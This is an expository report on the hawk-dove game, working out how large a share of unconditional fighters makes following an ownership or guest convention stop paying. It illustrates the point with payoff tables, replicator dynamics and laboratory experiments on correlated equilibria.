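# When a Hawk-Dove Convention Stops Being Worth Following: Unconditional Aggressors and the Collapse Threshold

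## The contest and the conventions that settle it

The hawk-dove game models a contest in which two parties want the same resource and each must decide whether to fight for it. Biologists apply it to animals disputing territory. Political scientists usually call it Chicken and apply it to stand-offs between states. A party that plays hawk fights, while one that plays dove shares the resource with another dove and gives way to a hawk. Two hawks harm each other, so each party would most like to be a hawk facing a dove.

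A population can avoid fighting by following a convention. If both parties can see which of them arrived first, they can let that decide who gives way. This rule works well while everyone follows it, but it is harder to say how long it stays worth following when some individuals always fight.

### The payoffs

The game has four payoffs: hd for a hawk that meets a dove, dd for a dove that meets a dove, dh for a dove that meets a hawk, and hh for a hawk that meets a hawk. The first letter is the player's own action. The game is hawk-dove when hd > dd > dh > hh. *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021), a simulation study of populations with stronger and weaker members, uses hd = 1, dd = 0.6, dh = 0.4 and hh = 0.

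| One's own action | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | hh = 0 | hd = 1 |
| Dove | dh = 0.4 | dd = 0.6 |

A player does better playing hawk against a dove (a payoff of 1 rather than 0.6) and dove against a hawk (0.4 rather than 0), so each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

Biologists came to the game while trying to explain why animals fight with restraint. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether restraint could benefit the individual animal. They simulated five strategies on a computer, running 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win earned 60 points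 and a serious injury lost 100. Their "Hawk" always attacked in earnest, while their "Mouse" never did and fled from anyone who did. Hawks averaged 80.0 against Mice but −19.5 against each other. Mice averaged 29.0 against each other and 19.5 against Hawks. From highest to lowest, these averages follow the order hd, dd, dh, hh, so the two strategies taken alone form a hawk-dove game. A population of Hawks could not last, because a rare Mouse would do better in it than the Hawks.

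In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) reduced the contest to two actions and two quantities, the version now familiar from textbooks. The resource is worth V, and injury reduces the payoff by an amount that they wrote as D and most later authors write as C. Two hawks are equally likely to win or be injured, so each expects (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove gets V and the dove gets 0, while two doves get V/2 each. These payoffs have the hawk-dove order only if C is larger than V; if V is larger, everybody fights.

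### A population without roles

Suppose first that the parties have nothing to tell them apart, and that each individual meets opponents at random. Let p be the chance that an opponent plays hawk. Then

- hawk earns p·hh + (1 − p)·hd;
- dove earns p·dh + (1 − p)·dd.

The two are equal when p takes the value

p* = (hd − dd) / [(hd − dd) + (dh − hh)].

A player gains hd − dd by playing hawk rather than dove against a dove, and dh − hh by playing dove rather than hawk against a hawk. In the classic game the formula reduces to V/C. With the running payoffs it gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or one half. This value, p*, is called the hawk threshold because hawk is the better action when the chance of facing a hawk is below p*, and dove is better when it is above.

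The threshold is also where the population tends to settle. If hawks are scarce, hawk has a higher payoff than dove and becomes more common; if they are plentiful, the reverse happens. In the running example, the population settles with hawks in half of all positions, and everyone earns 0.5, since hawk gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 and dove gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a population can produce this mixture in two ways. Every individual may play hawk half the time, or half the individuals may always play hawk and the other half never, and the payoffs are the same either way.

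This arrangement is wasteful because a quarter of all contests are fights between two hawks, in which both get nothing. In a population of only doves, each would earn 0.6, but that population would be unstable because a single hawk among doves earns 1.

### Roles, and the two conventions

Suppose both parties can see that one is the owner or host and the other is the intruder or visitor. Maynard Smith and Parker called such a difference an "uncorrelated asymmetry" if it affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. They doubted that any real difference between two animals is wholly without such effects. They studied the ideal case because, if a label alone can settle contests, a large difference in strength or stakes isn't needed to explain why animals settle them peacefully.

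A strategy must now specify what to do in each role, and two of the possible strategies avoid fights. Under the *ownership convention*, which biologists call "bourgeois", the owner plays hawk and the intruder plays dove. Under the *guest convention*, known in the literature as "paradoxical", "anti-bourgeois" or "host-guest", the owner plays dove and the intruder plays hawk. A follower is an individual who keeps to the convention in force in both roles. Under either convention, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4, so the average is 0.7 if everyone is owner and intruder equally often.

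The condition about equal turns matters because someone who was always the intruder under the ownership convention would earn 0.4, less than the 0.5 earned in a population without roles, and would still have no better reply to owners who fight.

Ownership is only one of many differences that could settle the contest. The biologist Ilan Eshel remarked that people could avoid just as many fights by giving priority to whoever has the longer thumb. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) use his example in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* to ask how populations come to use particular cues. The game itself does not favour ownership over thumb length, or the ownership convention over the guest convention, though some populations tend towards one of these two conventions for reasons outside the game.

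Avoiding every fight does not always raise the average payoff, either. Under the convention, the average is the midpoint of hd and dh, and whether that beats the mixed population's average also depends on the other payoffs. The philosopher Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, uses payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0, for which the convention's average is nearly double the mixed population's. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) discusses the game theorist Robert Aumann's version of Chicken, with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0. There the convention's average is slightly lower than the mixed population's, because doves who share get 6 each, which is enough to make up for the occasional fight.

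| Payoffs hd, dd, dh, hh | Hawks in the mixed population | Mixed population earns | Convention earns | Doves alone would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 (running example) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 (classic, V = 2, C = 4) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 7, 6, 2, 0 (Aumann's Chicken) | 1/3 | 4.67 | 4.5 | 6 |

The case for expecting conventions must therefore rest on what each individual gains by following them, not on their benefit to the population.

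### Why followers keep to the convention

An action is a *best response* if, given what opponents do, no other action has a higher payoff. In the running example, hawk is the only best response when opponents play hawk less than half the time, and dove is the only best response when they play hawk more than half the time. When they play hawk exactly half the time, both are best responses.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. It is *strict* if any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. One player choosing hawk and the other dove is a strict equilibrium, because switching alone would lower the hawk's payoff from 1 to 0.6 and the dove's from 0.4 to 0. The half-and-half mixture is also a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't strict, because hawk and dove both have an expected payoff of 0.5 against it, so a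 player loses nothing by changing.

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone in a population has it, no rare alternative can spread. Formally, the strategy must earn more against itself than any alternative earns against it. If an alternative ties, the strategy must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

Without roles, the half-and-half mixture passes this test. A pure hawk and a pure dove each earn 0.5 against the mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. But the mixture earns 0.2 against a hawk, where another hawk earns 0, and 0.8 against a dove, where another dove earns 0.6. Once roles exist, the mixture fails. If a few followers of the ownership convention appear in the mixed population, they earn 0.5 against the mixture, like everyone else, but 0.7 against each other. An individual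 playing the mixture earns only 0.5 against a follower, so the followers spread. Herrmann and Skyrms cite a general theorem from 1980 with the same implication. In population games with this kind of asymmetry, every evolutionarily stable strategy is pure, with no randomising in either role.

The convention itself passes easily. Here is what a rare individual earns in a population where everyone else follows the ownership convention:

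| Strategy of the rare individual | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ownership convention | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Unconditional hawk (hawk in both roles) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unconditional dove (dove in both roles) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Follows the guest convention | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last row shows why a population settled on one convention does not drift to the other, which would work equally well. By symmetry, the guest convention is just as secure once it is in place.

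In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974, players let their actions depend on some outside event. Skyrms describes it as a lottery run by a mediator, who draws an outcome and tells each player what to do. The arrangement is an equilibrium if each player, having heard the recommendation, can do no better than follow it, provided the others follow theirs. Under a hawk-dove convention, who arrived first replaces the mediator's draw. The owner plays hawk because the intruder is expected to play dove, and the intruder plays dove because the owner is expected to play hawk. Two players who randomised independently could not reproduce this pattern, because sometimes both would play hawk.

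### In what sense it is a convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened, so it became customary for the original caller to ring back. On Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) sets it out, everyone conforms to a convention, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences. If all but one conform, everyone prefers that the last person conform too. A different regularity could also have solved the same problem. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

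The ownership convention has an obvious alternative in the guest convention, and it sustains itself. It fails the requirement that everyone prefer general conformity. An intruder who gives way gets 0.4, and would get 0.6 if the owner broke the rule and played dove. In Oberlin a lapse by either party hurt both. In hawk-dove a lapse by the owner is a gift to the intruder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly denies that the ownership rule is a convention in Lewis's sense, following the economist Robert Sugden. (The matrix it prints for the game is unfortunate, since it gives 1/2 to each of two hawks and 0 to a dove that meets a hawk, so that hawk pays more whatever the other does. The argument needs payoffs in the order used here.)

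In *Convention as Correlated Equilibrium*, Vanderschraaf (1995) widened the definition of a convention to any correlated equilibrium in which every agent wants his or her intended action to be common knowledge. That condition fits hawk-dove poorly, because an intruder who means to give way might well prefer the owner not to know it. In work from 1998 onwards, Vanderschraaf defined a convention as a strict correlated equilibrium together with suitable common knowledge among the parties. Skyrms explains that an equilibrium is strict if anyone who deviates alone does worse, whatever the effect on others. Chicken was one of the cases Vanderschraaf used to argue for the change. Both hawk-dove conventions meet this definition if the parties have the required common knowledge. In roughly this sense, Herrmann and Skyrms speak of "correlated conventions" and Foley and colleagues treat the two rules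 as paradigm cases. Biologists do not require common knowledge. Maynard Smith and Parker report, for example, that when a male dung fly attacks another that has already mounted a female, the two usually settle the contest within seconds in the owner's favour.

All of these definitions concern a convention's stability against very few offenders. In a strict equilibrium, a player who deviates alone does worse, and an evolutionarily stable strategy resists mutants while they are rare. Neither guarantees that a convention will survive a standing minority of unconditional hawks, who ignore the roles and always fight. Maynard Smith and Price already imagined species with deviant members who "fight recklessly against every opponent", and suggested that ordinary members would gain by learning to recognise and avoid them. A follower who cannot recognise them will sometimes play hawk as the convention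 requires, end up in a fight and get 0 instead of the 0.4 from giving way. This happens more often as the number of unconditional hawks grows.

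## When following the convention is a best response

Suppose a share x of a large population are unconditional hawks, a share d are unconditional doves, and everyone else follows the convention in force. Individuals meet at random, take each role half the time, and don't know an opponent's type before a contest. Suppose also, for now, that all are equally strong and know their roles, since unequal strength or misread roles would change the answer.

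Under the convention, a player plays hawk in the aggressive role and dove in the yielding role. Following it is a best response only if each action is a best response in its role. This can be true in one role but not the other, so each role needs its own calculation. *Nash Equilibria in the Response Strategy of Correlated Games* (2018) treats games with a mediator similarly, letting players follow each possible suggestion with its own probability.

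### The aggressive role

A player in the aggressive role faces an opponent in the yielding role. Followers play dove there, and so do unconditional doves. Only unconditional hawks fight, so the chance of meeting a hawk is x. With x in place of p, hawk and dove earn what they earn in a population without roles, and the difference between the two is the gain from fighting:

(1 − x)(hd − dd) − x(dh − hh).

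The first term is what a player gains by claiming the resource from opponents who give way, and the second is what the player loses by claiming it from opponents who fight. With S = (hd − dd) + (dh − hh), the expression simplifies to S(p* − x), where p* = (hd − dd)/S is the hawk threshold. Fighting in the aggressive role is therefore better than giving way as long as x is below p*.

Foley and colleagues derive this condition by comparing a follower of the guest convention with an unconditional dove. Both play dove as hosts, so their payoffs can differ only when they are guests. The formula in the supplement also allows for unequal strength. Without that allowance, and with the paper's value of 0 for hh, it reduces to p*.

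### The yielding role

Foley and colleagues do not work out the other half of the convention, but an original derivation needs only the same steps with the roles reversed. A player in the yielding role faces an opponent in the aggressive role. Followers and unconditional hawks both play hawk there, and only unconditional doves do not. The chance of meeting a hawk is therefore 1 − d, and the gain from giving way is

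(1 − d)(dh − hh) − d(hd − dd) = S(1 − p* − d).

Giving way pays as long as d is below 1 − p*.

The textbook condition for the ownership convention is a special case of this. According to a University of Maryland lecture slide, bourgeois is the pure evolutionarily stable strategy in the classic game if V is less than C. In a population of only followers, fighting in the aggressive role gains V/2, which is always positive. Giving way in the yielding role gains (C − V)/2, which is positive only if C exceeds V, so the condition that V be less than C comes entirely from the yielding role.

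Each of the two conditions contains only one of the two shares. Unconditional hawks do not make yielding less attractive, because they behave like followers in the aggressive role, and unconditional doves do not make claiming riskier, because they behave like followers in the yielding role.

### Two worked cases

With the running payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, a player who fights in the aggressive role gets 0 from hawks and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 − x. A player who plays dove there gets 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, or 0.6 − 0.2x. The gain from fighting is therefore 0.4 − 0.8x, or 0.8(0.5 − x), so the threshold is a hawk share of one half. In the yielding role, the gain from giving way is 0.8(0.5 − d), so the convention also holds there until the share of doves reaches one half.

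The second case is the classic game with V = 4 and C = 10. Two hawks get (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each, a hawk gets 4 from a dove, a dove gets nothing from a hawk, and two doves get 2 each. In the aggressive role, hawk earns 4(1 − x) − 3x = 4 − 7x and dove earns 2(1 − x). Hawk therefore earns 2 − 5x more than dove, so the threshold is x = 0.4, which equals V/C. In the yielding role, dove earns 2d and hawk earns 4d − 3(1 − d). Dove therefore earns 3 − 5d more than hawk, so giving way is the better response until doves make up 0.6 of the population.

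| Share of unconditional hawks, x | Hawk earns (running payoffs) | Dove earns (running payoffs) | Gain from fighting, 0.8(0.5 − x) | Gain from fighting with V = 4, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 | −1.00 |

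The reward for fighting falls steadily from the first hawk onwards. At the threshold, the best action changes abruptly, but no one's payoff does. Just below the threshold, the gain from fighting is so small that someone learning from experience could easily miss it.

*An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2016) lists payoffs for four strategies, averaged over the two roles, which can be used to check the second case. With V = 4 and C = 10, a follower gets −1.5 against an unconditional hawk, while an unconditional dove gets 0. Against a follower, a follower gets 2 and a dove gets 1. Against a dove, a follower gets 3 and a dove gets 2. The follower's average lead over the dove is therefore (1 − x) − 1.5x, or 1 − 2.5x, which reaches zero at x = 0.4, as expected. This lead is half of the 2 − 5x found above because followers and doves act differently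 only in the aggressive role, which they occupy half the time.

The shortcut V/C works only when two doves split the prize without loss. A teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross uses payoffs of 50, 15, 0 and −25, so two doves get 15 each, much less than half of the 50 a hawk takes from a dove. The threshold share of hawks is then 35/(35 + 25), or about 0.58, whereas it would be 0.5 if the doves got 25 each. When sharing is wasteful, a player has more reason to claim the whole resource and will tolerate more hawks before giving up the claim. A player who defers will correspondingly tolerate fewer doves, up to a share of about 0.42, before claiming the resource instead.

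In a small group, x has to be the share of hawks among a player's possible opponents, which is slightly different from their share of the whole group. In a group of 20 with the running payoffs, a follower should still fight in the aggressive role if 9 of the other 19 members are hawks (47%), but not if 10 are (53%).

### Why the threshold is the hawk share of the mixed equilibrium

The value of x at which followers should stop claiming equals the share of hawks at which a population without roles settles, because a follower in the aggressive role has the same two actions and the same four payoffs as a player without roles. Knowing the roles helps the follower predict what the opponent will do, but it does not change the payoffs. Once the follower knows that the opponent will play hawk with probability x, the label "owner" or "visitor" does not affect which action is better.

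In a population without roles, the share of hawks settles at p*. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* confirmed this by simulating a freely mixing population. With the benefit held at 6 and costs between 6.67 and 14, the share of hawks evolved to the predicted value, benefit divided by cost. (When this ratio went above 0.9, the doves disappeared by chance and the population died out.) In a population with a convention, p* is instead a boundary, and hawks may or may not become common enough to reach it.

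An observer cannot tell how near a population is to the boundary by counting how often individuals play hawk, because what matters is how often they do so in the yielding role. When everyone follows the convention, one party to every contest plays hawk, so hawks occupy half of all positions. With V = 4 and C = 10, that is above the threshold of 0.4, yet nobody has any reason to stop following. Kohli and Haslam's remark that the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game corresponds to the two conventions is therefore misleading. In their model, that equilibrium corresponds to a population in which a share V/C always play hawk and the rest always play dove.

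In that population x = p* and d = 1 − p*, no followers are left, and both halves of the convention exactly break even. Kohli and Haslam find that rare followers of either convention have a growth rate of zero there, and note that their linear method cannot settle whether the population is stable. The two conditions show that the gain from following rises with the number of followers. If followers of one convention replace a tenth of the hawks and a tenth of the doves, then with the running payoffs x and d both fall from 0.5 to 0.45, and following gains 0.04 in each role.

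Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, call an equilibrium state-robust if it remains a best response when the make-up of the population differs slightly from what was assumed. In hawk-dove without roles, they find that hawk's advantage over dove is (V − Cx)/2 when a share x of the population plays hawk. This advantage is zero only at x = V/C, so any error in the assumed share makes one of the two actions strictly better than the mixture. Strict pure equilibria, by contrast, are always state-robust. With roles, a convention is a strict pure equilibrium, so their theorem guarantees it some margin of safety, but does not give the margin's size, which is p* for unconditional hawks and 1 − p* for unconditional doves.

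### Which half fails first

Under the ownership convention, an owner who expects more than a share p* of intruders to fight does better to play dove and give up the claim the convention grants. Intruders have as much reason as ever to play dove. Hawk is the worst reply to a hawk, so when hawks are this common, the best response is to play dove in both roles rather than to fight more.

An intruder who expects more than a share 1 − p* of owners to play dove does better by challenging them than by giving way. Owners still do better by claiming their property, so the best response is to play hawk in both roles.

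The two halves of the convention cannot fail together, because x would have to exceed p* and d would have to exceed 1 − p*, making the two shares sum to more than 1. The payoffs determine which half fails more easily. A higher cost of fighting, C, lowers p*, so it takes fewer unconditional hawks to stop owners claiming and more unconditional doves to stop intruders giving way. If C rises from 10 to 20 with V still at 4, owners stop claiming when unconditional hawks exceed 20% of the population, and intruders stop giving way when unconditional doves exceed 80%.

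A further original extension adds a share g of people who follow the opposite convention. They fight in the yielding role, as unconditional hawks do, and play dove in the aggressive role, as unconditional doves do. Claiming is therefore the better response while x + g is below p*, and giving way is the better response while d + g is below 1 − p*. Both halves of the convention can now fail at once, but only if followers of the opposite convention outnumber followers of the first.

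Suppose a population is split evenly between the two conventions, with V = 4 and C = 10. Anyone who claims the resource or gives way meets a hawk half the time. Giving way pays more than claiming whenever that chance exceeds 0.4, so followers do better to give way in either role. An unconditional dove earns 1 on average, a follower of either convention earns 0.75, and an unconditional hawk earns 0.5. Kohli and Haslam's stability analysis also shows that doves can invade an evenly split population when C is more than twice V. Disagreement about which convention is in force can thus have the same effect as an influx of hawks, even if nobody always fights.

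### Three senses of failure

The threshold is the point at which following the convention stops being in an individual's interest. People may also say that a convention has failed because hardly anyone still follows it, or because it leaves the group worse off than it could be, but neither has to happen at the threshold.

In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) discusses how a rule acquires moral force. One of his conditions is that almost everyone in the community follows the rule. A separate condition, which he says any convention must satisfy, is that following the rule is in each individual's interest provided that his opponents follow it too. People can fail to follow a rule that would benefit them, or keep claiming what the rule gives them out of habit after x has passed p*, even though they lose by it.

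*Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto, 2021) gives the clearest example of how a convention can disappear while following it is still worthwhile. In its model, individuals compare their payoff with that of the opponent they have just met, and may copy the opponent if the opponent did better. When an owner who follows the ownership convention meets an unconditional hawk, they fight and get the same payoff, so neither copies the other. An intruder who follows the convention gives way to a hawk, gets less than the hawk, and may become one. Since meetings between followers and hawks never turn a hawk into a follower, the population drifts towards hawks alone, although individuals who maximised their expected payoff would all end up following the convention. With the payoffs used throughout this report and only 5% hawks, a follower gains 0.36 by fighting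 in the aggressive role and 0.4 by giving way in the yielding role, but this kind of imitation would still erode the convention.

Doubt about other people can have a similar effect. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) privately advised laboratory subjects how to play a hawk-dove game. Subjects were reluctant to follow some of the advice when they faced other people, but followed it against robots that always did as advised, even when a human subject received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that the reluctance came from uncertainty about what opponents expected, not from concern for others' payoffs. The design left little room for such doubt, because following the advice to play dove was a best response only by a tie, even if every opponent obeyed. The payoffs were 48, 39, 9 and 3, which put the threshold at 0.6, and a subject advised to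 play dove would meet a hawk with a probability of exactly 0.6 if all opponents followed their advice.

Equal payoffs do not guarantee equal compliance. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) gave subjects advice by two methods, one public and one private. Both methods had the same expected payoff in equilibrium, but subjects followed the advice at significantly different rates.

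Following a convention can be the best choice for each follower even when followers would all do better without it. With the running payoffs and no unconditional doves, followers average 0.7 against each other and 0.2 against hawks, or 0.7 − 0.5x overall. If they all played dove in both roles, they would average 0.6 − 0.2x, which is higher once hawks make up more than a third of the population. Between one third and one half, then, followers would be better off if none of them claimed anything, but each gains by continuing to claim. A successful claim raises the claimant's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and lowers the opponent's from 0.6 to 0.4, and the claimant has no reason to count the opponent's loss. If the hawks' payoffs count as well, the average is higher without the convention once hawks exceed one eighth of the population. Above one half, followers do better by giving up the convention, both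 individually and as a group. With 60% hawks, for example, they average 0.40 and would average 0.48 as doves.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, ran an experiment that separates all three senses. It involved 192 subjects, who played Chicken with payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 0, for which p* is 0.4. In 20 of the 40 rounds, each subject received a private recommendation to play hawk or dove, drawn from probabilities that the experimenters had announced. Four treatments used different probabilities:

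- "Nash" recommendations always told one player to play hawk and the other to play dove, as a convention does.
- "Good" recommendations did so two thirds of the time, and otherwise told both to play dove.
- "Bad" recommendations told both to play hawk a fifth of the time, and otherwise gave one player each action.
- "Very good" recommendations told both to play dove 80% of the time, and otherwise gave one player each action.

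The gains below are new arithmetic from those probabilities, on the assumption that the opponent obeys.

| Recommendations | Average payoff if all obey | Gain from obeying "hawk" | Obeyed "hawk" | Gain from obeying "dove" | Obeyed "dove" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.00 | 2.00 | 56.7% | 3.00 | 77.7% |
| Good | 6.33 | 2.00 | 73.5% | 0.50 | 73.2% |
| Bad | 4.80 | 0.33 | 47.7% | 3.00 | 63.1% |
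| Very good | 6.80 | 2.00 | 51.1% | −1.44 | 60.8% |

Subjects who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would have obeyed "hawk" 40% of the time and "dove" 60% of the time, and averaged 5.4. Following the very good recommendations would have been best for the group, but they told too many subjects to play dove. A subject told to play dove faced an opponent who would also play dove with probability 8/9, well above the limit of 0.6, so playing hawk had a higher expected payoff. Subjects in that treatment obeyed "dove" about as often as chance would predict.

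The bad recommendations were worse for the group than the mixed equilibrium, but obeying them was a best response if the opponent obeyed too. Obeying "hawk" was only just worthwhile, because a third of the opponents a subject faced after being told to play hawk had been told the same. Many opponents disobeyed. At the observed rates, a subject told to play hawk would have met a hawk about 40.5% of the time, slightly above the 40% threshold beyond which dove is the better choice. A subject told to play dove would have met one 47.7% of the time, so playing dove was still the better choice. When Duffy and Feltovich compared subjects' earnings in the bad treatment, they likewise found that obeying "dove" was profitable and detected no benefit from obeying "hawk".

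## Why unconditional hawks lose to followers and can still end the convention

Followers should stop claiming once the share of hawks reaches the threshold p*, but hawks have no obvious way of becoming that common. In a population of only unconditional hawks and followers, a hawk who is no stronger than anyone else earns less than a follower, so hawks should dwindle from any starting share. They can still end a convention, because they make claiming less rewarding and so give doves an advantage over followers.

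### How strategies spread

A strategy *invades* a population if a few newcomers who use it earn more than the residents and therefore become more common. In biology they have more offspring, and in social life they attract more imitators. To follow events once the newcomers are no longer few, a model needs a rule for how shares change. The most widely used rule is the *replicator dynamics*, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. It makes the share of each strategy change at the rate

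share × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population).

Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less, and an absent strategy stays absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives a version that also divides by the average payoff, which changes only how fast the shares move.

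Under this rule, the ratio of one strategy to another grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, whatever other strategies are present. If hawks earned 0.1 more than doves, the ratio of hawks to doves would rise by about 10% per unit of time. The times below are in these units, whose real length depends on how quickly individuals breed or copy one another.

### Hawks among followers

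Hawks and followers act differently only in the yielding role, which they occupy half the time. If there are no unconditional doves, every opponent there plays hawk, so the follower gets dh and the hawk gets hh. The follower's lead is therefore

(dh − hh)/2,

and it is the same at every hawk share. In the running example it is 0.2. In the classic game it is (C − V)/4, or 1.5 when V = 4 and C = 10. Kohli and Haslam's payoffs show the same lead whether the opponent is a hawk or a follower.

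| Share of hawks, the rest being followers | A hawk earns | A follower earns | A rare dove would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

If followers' payoff stays 0.2 above hawks', the ratio of hawks to followers falls by about 18% per unit of time. A population that starts with 90% hawks has 50% after 11 units and 1% after 34. Hawks can get a higher payoff than followers only if unconditional doves make up more than 1 − p* of the population, because only then is fighting better than yielding in the yielding role.

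Kohli and Haslam calculate how fast each kind of deviant disappears when nearly everyone follows the convention. Doves decline at rate V/4, hawks at (C − V)/4, and followers of the opposite convention at C/4. With V = 4 and C = 10, these rates are 1, 1.5 and 2.5. If C were only slightly above V, hawks would disappear very slowly, because fighting would leave them only slightly worse off than giving way.

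The usual measure of a strategy's resistance to newcomers does not show when a hawk-dove convention will collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a *uniform invasion barrier* as a share of newcomers below which residents earn more than the newcomers, provided that all newcomers use the same strategy. For either hawk-dove convention, a short calculation puts the highest such barrier at one half, whatever the payoffs. Followers of the opposite convention earn more than residents once they outnumber them, and no other newcomers, including those who randomise, can do so at a smaller share. Yet with V = 4 and C = 10, following stops being a best response when hawks reach only 40% of the population. At 45%, followers still earn more than hawks, so the hawks are not invading, but a dove would earn more than either.

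### How hawks open the way for doves

In the running example, every additional ten percentage points of hawks lowers the payoffs to hawks and followers by 0.05 each, and the payoff to a rare dove by only 0.01. Hawks and followers both claim the resource in the aggressive role and get nothing when the opponent fights. A dove gives way, so it loses only the difference between sharing and deferring.

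In general, a follower earns S(p* − x)/2 more than a dove, where x is the hawk share and S is again (hd − dd) + (dh − hh). When x is above p*, this difference is negative, so doves earn more than followers. Followers still earn more than hawks, because hawks make up more than p* of the population and doves must therefore make up less than 1 − p*. This payoff order holds however the rest of the population divides between followers and doves. Doves therefore replace followers, and hawks decline relative to both.

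Since hawks are declining, a temporary surge does little harm. Suppose hawks suddenly make up 90% of a population, nearly all the rest are followers, and there is one dove for every thousand followers. Doves gain on followers until the hawk share has fallen to one half, about 11 units of time later. By then there are still fewer than three doves per thousand followers, and after that the doves decline. Hawks can end the convention only if they stay above the threshold long enough for doves to take over, so something other than their payoffs must keep them there.

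### A fixed share of committed hawks

The simplest way to model this is to assume that some individuals, known as zealots or committed players, never change their strategy. *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots* (Masuda, 2012) adds players who cooperate regardless of payoff to a population of ordinary learners. Masuda acknowledges that evolution would not produce such players unless other games or forces were at work. They may have no interest in material payoffs, or they may value the outcomes differently from everyone else. Either explanation could equally apply to a person who always fights. Hawks could also keep arriving from elsewhere, or be strong enough to profit from fighting.

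Suppose committed hawks make up a fixed share h of the population, and everyone else either follows the convention or plays dove in both roles. If h is below p*, a follower earns more than a dove, so followers take over the rest of the population. If h is above p*, doves take over. No mix of followers and doves is stable. With the running example's payoffs, everyone else eventually follows the convention if 40% of the population are committed hawks, and no one does if 60% are.

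The population that remains after a collapse consists of committed hawks and unconditional doves. Ownership no longer predicts what anyone will do. With 60% hawks, the change has these effects:

| With 60% committed hawks | The rest follow the convention | The rest play dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Each of the others earns | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Average over the population | 0.28 | 0.43 |
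| Contests that end in a fight | 60% | 36% |

Fights are less common after the collapse. Under the convention, the party in the aggressive role plays hawk, so a fight breaks out whenever the other party is a committed hawk. After the collapse, everyone except the committed hawks plays dove, so a fight requires two committed hawks.

The hawks' payoff doubles because only other hawks now resist them. They still earn less than the doves, but the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.08 and would vanish if hawks made up exactly half the population. A convention thus puts hawks at a steady disadvantage, and its collapse removes much of it. In Foley and colleagues' simulations with random meetings and very unequal strength, the population also ends up divided into pure hawks and pure doves, though there strength sustains the hawks.

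### Whether the convention returns when hawks become fewer

The follower's lead over the dove, S(p* − x)/2, depends on the share of hawks but not on the share of followers. Followers and doves both give way in the yielding role, so claiming is equally profitable against either. If 49% of the population are committed hawks and the rest are doves except for one follower, that follower earns only 0.004 more than a dove. Its lead would be the same if the convention were intact and all the other non-hawks were followers.

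With the hawk share fixed and only one convention available, the threshold is therefore the same in both directions. If committed hawks rise from 45% to 55%, followers disappear, and if the hawks fall back to 45%, a few surviving followers can restore the convention.

Most research on committed minorities deals with *coordination games*, in which each person wants to do what others do. In these games, the change usually cannot be undone in this way. In the social part of the model in *Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025), a committed minority always voices opinion A, while everyone else starts with B and voices the most frequent of the last few opinions they heard. If people remember three opinions, the model's formula implies that A takes over once the committed minority exceeds one ninth of the population, or about 11%. Once A has taken over, people remember only A,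 so even if the committed minority changed their minds one by one, or left, nobody else would have a reason to return to B.

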